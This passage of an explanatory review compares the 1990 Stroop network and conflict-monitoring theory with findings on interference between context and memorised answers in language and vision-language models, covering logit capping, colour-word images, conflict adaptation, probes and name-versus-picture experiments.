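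The corresponding question about people is also open. Parris and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot clearly separate conflict between meanings from conflict between responses. They find stronger evidence for a different source of interference, *task conflict*, in which any readable string prompts people to read when they should be naming a colour. The word "table" and the invented word "fanit" can both slow colour naming, although neither names a colour. The 1990 network has no equivalent, because its only words are RED and GREEN.

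### The missing agreement condition

Wang's experiment has conflict and neutral prompts but no *congruent* prompts, in which the definition and the familiar association support the same answer. It therefore cannot measure facilitation or test whether facilitation is smaller than interference, as it is in the Stroop task.

A full set of conditions could use "hospital" as the contextual answer every time, with "forest" as its rival:

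| Condition | Definition in the prompt | Answer that the familiar word favours |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | "doctor" means "hospital" | "hospital" |
| Neutral | "class" means "hospital" | neither |
| Conflict | "tree" means "hospital" | "forest" |

Facilitation would be the congruent margin minus the neutral margin.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* comes closest to such a comparison. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 pairs made from 30 words. For example, after being told to read "letter" as "mouse", the model could complete a sentence about a cat's prey with "letter". The average probability of such completions rose from 0% without the instruction to 59% with it. The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the test. If the sentence used the word in the new way, as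 in "The letter eats crumbs", the probabilities hardly changed. If it implied the opposite redefinition, the model's preference reversed.

This resembles the Stroop imbalance, since disagreement has a much larger effect than agreement. But the instruction and the added sentence are both part of the prompt, so the experiment doesn't compare context with memory. The agreeing sentence may also do little because it repeats what the instruction already established. A ceiling effect is a less obvious explanation because the average is only 59%, although some pairs could be close to 100% and others close to 0%.

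### Adding logits and saturating units

A congruent condition would also show whether a transformer combines its sources the way the Stroop network does. In that network, facilitation is smaller than interference because the response units *saturate*, meaning that their activation levels off as it approaches 1.

A transformer's logits correspond to the inputs to the Stroop model's response units before the logistic function. Elhage and colleagues note that, unusually for a neural network, no activation function acts on the residual stream itself. In most models, the logits also have no upper limit, so facilitation and interference would be equal if a familiar word shifted the margin by the same amount in either direction.

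Suppose the neutral margin is 3 and the familiar word adds or subtracts 2. The table shows the margin and the contextual answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

| Condition | Margin | Contextual answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 5 | 99.3% |
| Neutral | 3 | 95.3% |
| Conflict | 1 | 73.1% |

Facilitation and interference are equal when measured in margins, but in shares the gain is 4 percentage points and the loss is 22. This imbalance comes entirely from the conversion to probabilities. An imbalance in the margins would be more informative, because it would require an interaction inside the model. For example, an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to the contextual answer can increase that weight only slightly but can reduce it a lot. Equal effects on the margins would not prove that the sources are independent, since an interaction could happen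 to affect both conditions equally.

Gemma-2 models are an exception, and four of Wang's eleven models belong to this family. They pass each raw logit through a function that keeps it between −30 and 30:

final logit = 30 × tanh(raw logit / 30)

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, the raw logits of the competing answers were typically about 42 in magnitude, where the cap's curve is already flattening. At a raw logit of +42, adding 5 raises the final logit by only 0.93, while subtracting 5 lowers it by 1.25. Gemma-2 could therefore show a Stroop-like imbalance in its margins even if all the effects before the cap were additive. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the cap without changing the weights, most of the differences they had measured between Gemma-2 and other models disappeared. A test of facilitation should therefore use either Gemma-2's raw logits or a model without a cap.

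### Colour words as text

Wang's scores measure how far a familiar word shifts a margin, but they cannot be compared directly with human performance. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of models and people. They gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the Stroop task, in which a written label replaced the ink colour and the model had to name the label and ignore the colour word. The human results came from 521 people who had done the ordinary task.

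| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when label or ink and word agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy when they conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Answers that repeat the distracting word in a conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

Conflict reduced the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points and people's by 5. When the models made errors under conflict, they mostly answered with the distracting word. People make this error too, but the 1990 network almost never does.

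The gap was smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. On average, they gave the distracting word 8.9 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 33.4 points across all 54 models. Only four of the nine exceeded the human rate. Their extra loss of accuracy from conflict was 4.3 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Across all 54 models, however, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between model size and interference.

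A model that always read the word would get every agreeing trial right and every conflicting trial wrong, so high accuracy on the agreeing trials does not show that a model understood the task. The average of 55.5% could therefore combine models that name the label but sometimes make errors with models that mostly do the wrong task. Hou and colleagues recorded only behaviour, so their results cannot show which components produced the errors or where in the network the two answers competed.

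CogBattery also has agreeing and conflicting Stroop trials but no neutral ones, the opposite gap from Wang's experiment. The 37-point difference between them therefore combines facilitation and interference in unknown proportions. The kind of conflict also differs, because the label and the distracting word are both in the prompt and neither is a memorised answer. The model processes both as text, so the task lacks the contrast between practised reading and less practised colour naming that produces the Stroop effect in the 1990 network.

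## Colour-word conflict, timing and conflict monitoring in vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can give them Stroop's original stimulus, a colour word printed in coloured ink, which they can't show to a text-only model. Most of these models use an encoder to turn the image into a series of vectors, which the transformer processes at their own positions alongside the words of the prompt. Images also help researchers study timing, because a transformer seems to need more layers to recognise a building from a photograph than from its name.

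### Measuring conflict and raising control

The 1990 network keeps the same setting of its task demand units however hard the trials are, whereas people adjust. For example, words interfere less with people's colour naming when conflicting trials are common than when they are rare. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that the brain measures how much conflict a trial produces and strengthens control on the trials that follow. They called this *conflict monitoring*.

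They used a later version of the Stroop network, in which the pathways only excite the responses and the two response units inhibit each other. Conflict, by their definition, is the simultaneous activation of units that inhibit each other:

conflict = − sum over i and j of (activation of i × activation of j × weight between i and j)

Inhibitory weights are negative, so the minus sign in the formula makes the result positive. Princeton University's programmed version of the model, *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, uses a weight of −2 between the response units. The sum counts the pair once in each direction, so conflict equals 4 × the "red" unit's activation × the "green" unit's activation.

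| Activation of "red" | Activation of "green" | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows illustrate a criticism in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020). They have the same score, although "red" is far ahead in one and level with "green" in the other.

A monitoring unit passes the conflict on trial t to the control system, which sets its level for the next trial:

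control(t+1) = λ × control(t) + (1 − λ) × (α × conflict(t) + β)

Here α and β convert conflict into units of control, and λ determines how slowly control changes. In the Stroop simulation λ was 0.95, so each trial moved control a twentieth of the way towards the level set by that trial's conflict. Control then set the input to the task demand unit for colour naming. With this loop added, the network showed less interference when conflicting trials were common, as people do.

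The loop also explains *conflict adaptation*, which is better performance on a conflict trial that follows another conflict trial. In 1992, Gratton, Coles and Donchin found this in the flanker task, where people respond to the middle letter of a string such as SSHSS. After a conflicting string, people responded faster if the next string also conflicted but more slowly if it was uniform. Psychologists have other explanations for such effects. *Dissociating selectivity adjustments from temporal learning* compares monitoring with the idea that people learn from recent trials when to respond.

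### Colour words as images

Colour words also interfere with identifying ink colour in vision-language models. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on images of ten colour words, each printed in ten inks. Two of the models, CLIP and SigLIP-2, generate no text but turn an image and a sentence into vectors and score how well they match. Choosing among sentences such as "The text is written in red color", CLIP picked the right ink for all ten images where word and ink agreed, but for only 18 of the 90 where they conflicted. It picked the right word for 88 of those 90. When the letters were scrambled into nonwords, CLIP picked the right ink about 78% of the time, so it can detect the ink when there is no colour word to read.

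The 1990 Stroop network may explain why CLIP does so badly. CLIP encodes the image separately from the sentence, so a question about ink cannot change how strongly the image's vector represents the word. This resembles giving both of the Stroop network's pathways full attention, which makes the network respond with the word. Teker and colleagues' measurements of CLIP's vectors fit this comparison. The part representing the word had an average length of 6.36, compared with 2.99 for the part representing the ink, and the ink parts for different colours pointed in similar directions. Swapping one word's part for another's always changed which word CLIP chose, while swapping the ink's part worked in only 37% of cases. The ink figure may be too low because the method could miss colour information that is spread more widely.

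Models that generate text can use an instruction, but their accuracy depends heavily on its wording. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink in 60% of conflicting images when the prompt asked only for the ink colour, and in 31% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Seven of the eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models do much better on this task.

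### Two colour words in a row

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested for conflict adaptation in 13 open-weight models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families. Each image showed two colour words, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. Each word either agreed or conflicted with its own ink. The two words never shared a colour, so a model could not reuse its first answer. Hu measured the log probability of the correct second answer.

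In 12 of the 13 models, a conflicting second word was easier after a conflicting first word than after an agreeing one. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, showed the reverse, but it named every ink correctly, so the task was probably too easy to reveal adaptation. The paper gives exact error rates for only one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, which made Stroop errors on 17.5% of conflicting second words after an agreeing first word and on 2.5% after a conflicting one.

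Hu then examined this model's internal features with transcoders, which are related to the sparse autoencoders that SpARE uses. The transcoders were trained on Qwen3 4B, the language model on which InternVL 3.5 4B is built, so they may not fit InternVL's altered weights perfectly. Hu compared feature activations with and without red ink, and with and without the word RED, and grouped the features that tended to be active together.

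| What the features respond to | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| The word RED | Layers 3 to 15 | Layers 19 to 33 |
| Red ink | Layers 8 to 11 | Layers 19 to 33 |

The word and ink groups share some features in both the early and the late layers. The Stroop model would predict the late sharing, since both sources have to support the same spoken colour, but not the early sharing, because its colour and word pathways have no units in common before the responses. The early word group has more features than the early ink group, which Hu likens to the greater automaticity of reading in people. In the late layers, however, the ink group is larger, and the number of features is a poor guide to how strongly they affect the answer. The Stroop model's pathways have equal numbers of units and differ only in their weights.

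### A monitor or a worked example?

Hu also found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active on a conflicting second word when the first word had conflicted too. A conflict-monitoring system should contain features like these. Ablating the group made Stroop errors much more common but barely affected the model's answers for words that agreed with their ink.

| First word | Second word | Stroop errors before ablation | Stroop errors after ablation |
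|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with its ink | Conflicts | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicts with its ink | Conflicts | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The features evidently help the model to name the ink, but they don't seem to produce the adaptation. If they carried the effect of the first conflict to the second word, ablating them should have made the two rows similar. Before the ablation, the odds of a Stroop error were about eight times as high after an agreeing word as after a conflicting one, and with the features ablated they were still more than five times as high. The features are also active in many unrelated contexts, and the ablated model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, so the features may help it follow the instruction more generally.

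A simpler explanation for the adaptation is that the first word serves as an example. Suppose the first word is GREEN in red ink. When the model names the second ink, it has already written "red", which is correct only if the task is to name inks. If the first word is RED in red ink, "red" is correct for either task, so it doesn't show which one is meant. Hu acknowledges that conflict may help partly by making the task clearer. A transformer can attend directly to its earlier answer, so it can benefit from that answer without a monitoring unit or a stored level of control.

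Hu's experiment lacks two conditions that would help to separate the explanations. One would replace the first word with a row of red Xs. Naming their ink colour demonstrates the task without any conflict, so it should help with the next word if the first item works as an example, but not if the model is responding to conflict. The other would begin with a different kind of conflict, such as a flanker string. If that helped with colour naming, it would be hard to argue that the first item was working as an example of the task.

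### Reading a conflict from activations

Monitoring requires a signal that conflict is present, and researchers can detect one in language models when the context contradicts a memorised answer. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama-3 8B questions with passages that either supported or contradicted the model's memorised answer. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations at the last position. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, rose from about layer 8 and peaked at around 90% at layer 14.

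A second probe predicted which source the model would follow in a conflict, and performed best at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. Their later steering method, SpARE, also worked best in this model at layers 13 to 16. But the two probes were trained on different distinctions, and one may be harder to read than the other, so the order of their peaks doesn't show that the selection depends on the detection.

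A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. When the 1990 Stroop network names red ink, the activation for "red" settles at 0.63 if the word is GREEN and at 0.82 if the word is RED. A probe that classified anything below 0.7 as a conflict would be right every time, yet the network has no unit that monitors conflict, and nothing in it responds to the difference. The lower activation is a by-product of competition between the word and the ink colour. Llama's signal could likewise reflect lower confidence in the answer, or something odd about passages that an experimenter has altered. To show that the model uses the signal, a researcher would have to change it while leaving the passage and the memory alone, then check whether the model's choice of source changed.

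*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conflicts in the input from conflicts that become active while a model reasons. In three vision-language models that write out their reasoning, 78% to 90% of the inputs with a built-in conflict led to an active one. Probes detected active conflicts best in the middle and late layers. Given one token from a conflicting stretch of reasoning and one from elsewhere, they would score the first higher 93% to 99% of the time. However, another language model had labelled the conflicts by reading the finished text, so the probes may partly detect that the model is already writing about a contradiction, rather than a signal that comes before it.

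### Names and pictures

Showing an entity in a picture instead of naming it can change whether a model gives the contextual or the memorised answer. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven vision-language models a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The prompt then asked about the same entity, either naming it or showing it in a picture. They kept only entities that the model could recognise and facts that it could recall in both formats. The table shows the percentage of memorised answers for three kinds of fact.

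| Model | Building's country: name | Picture | Artwork's artist: name | Picture | Celebrity's occupation: name | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 | 9.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 | 25.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 77.2 |

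Pictures favoured memory in every model here except Gemma-3-27B. The gap was small or absent for some other facts, such as birth years.

Three interventions on the smaller models suggest why. The researchers first ablated the MLPs at the entity's positions, five layers at a time. In the standard account of recall, these MLPs add facts about a subject. Ablating the early or middle ones moved the model strongly towards the contextual answer when the entity was shown as a picture, but had much less effect when it was given by name.

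Recall from names might be weaker, or the context might be suppressing it. To test this, the researchers stopped the entity's positions from attending to the false statement in the early layers. When the entity was named, the model shifted strongly towards the memorised answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they repeated the block but restored the entity's MLP outputs to their unblocked values, so the false statement must have been acting largely through those MLPs. When the entity was pictured, blocking attention had only a small effect.

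Finally, they tested whether the model gives more memorised answers for pictures than for names because it recognises pictures too late. In *back-patching*, they took the activations at the picture's positions from a later layer of a run without the false statement and put them into the first layer, so that the model began with a picture it had already recognised. Memorised answers fell to near the rate for names, although in Ministral this happened only with activations from quite late layers.

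These results conflict with the Stroop model more directly than most of the evidence from text. In the Stroop model, the two sources interfere only at the response, whereas here the false statement changes what the memory route contributes before any answer reaches the last position. Paraselli and colleagues call this suppression. Their measure is the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, which alone can't distinguish suppression from the MLPs adding support for Tokyo. But if the MLPs had been adding support, ablating them would have moved the output towards the memorised answer, and with names it had little effect.

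The speed explanation needs some qualification. In another test, a picture replaced the name in the false statement, which now read "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo." Questions that used the name then produced more memorised answers, and questions that used the identical picture produced fewer. A different photograph of the same entity reduced them less. The model presumably recognises the identical picture no sooner than before, but it can match the two copies without knowing what they show. The outcome seems to depend on whether the question and the false statement match in the early layers, and slow recognition is one reason why they may not.

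### Layers as a kind of time

Paraselli and colleagues describe something close to a race, measured in layers instead of milliseconds. The false statement can hold back recall if the model recognises the entity early enough, but otherwise recall has already happened. A race could not explain the Stroop effect in people, because colours that appeared before the word still did not interfere with reading. In these models, giving the picture a comparable head start through back-patching does change the outcome.

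Layer depth resembles time in that each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. But the Stroop network applies the same weights on every cycle and runs until an evidence accumulator reaches a threshold, whereas a standard transformer has different weights in each layer, a fixed number of layers and no threshold. The layer at which two answers separate is therefore not equivalent to a reaction time, because the remaining layers still run and may reverse the result.

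A model gets more time to compute if it writes more tokens before it answers, since each new token passes through all the layers and can draw on earlier ones. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by asking models to name the entity, reason briefly and then answer. In Ministral-3-8B, memorised answers fell by about 29 percentage points for both names and pictures, so the gap between the formats stayed at about 30 points. The gap grew slightly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 24 to 27 points. It narrowed from 27 to 16 points in Gemma-3-12B, but only because memorised answers became more common for names. Identifying the entity and reasoning first did not reliably help the models treat pictures as they treated names.

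### Does more computation reduce interference?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, instead use the number of parameters as a stand-in for time. They tested 47 vision-language models on 4,410 tasks. Some tasks were ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, while others put misleading labels on photographs, such as the word "skateboard" on a tennis racket. In the harder "squared" versions, the answer options contained a second conflict.

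| Task | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the ink of a colour word | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Naming an object with a word printed over it | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Judging an attribute, such as a mood, with a misleading label | 97.1% | 56.2% |
| Squared Stroop | 59.1% | 36.6% |

The classic colour-word conflict lowered these models' accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance variation. The paper also reports that average accuracy on all the standard tasks fell from 85% to 57%. That is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which only one of the ten kinds of standard task, judging attributes, shows a fall that large.

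On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, smaller models lost accuracy under conflict and larger ones mostly did not. On the squared tasks, small models scored at chance with or without a conflict, while larger models scored above chance without a conflict and below chance with one. Wang and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people must answer at a fixed moment. People given less than about 200 milliseconds guess, those given slightly longer often follow the distractor, and those given more than about 400 milliseconds usually answer correctly. In this comparison, a large model facing a squared task is like a person who has had time to read the distractor but not to overcome it.

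The curve for people shows the same kind of system given more or less time, whereas each point on the curve for models is a different network. Larger models usually have more training data and better image encoders, so their advantage might come from stronger colour recognition or from a better grasp of the instruction. Wang and colleagues treat the below-chance scores as evidence that models are processing the conflict and not taking a shortcut, but a model that always followed the distractor would produce the same pattern.

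Other comparisons of model size give mixed results, including the one by Hou and colleagues on the text-only Stroop task. In the experiments with names and pictures, the gap for artists shrank from 48 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 10 in the 72B version, but only from 49 to 47 between the 8B and 14B versions of Ministral-3. The gap disappeared in the larger Gemma-3 model, Gemma-3-27B. When Paraselli and colleagues stopped the entity's positions from attending to the false statement, this model moved towards the memorised answer for pictures as well as for names. This suggests that the larger model had learned to suppress recall in both formats, which is a change in what the network does and need not come from having more time to do it.
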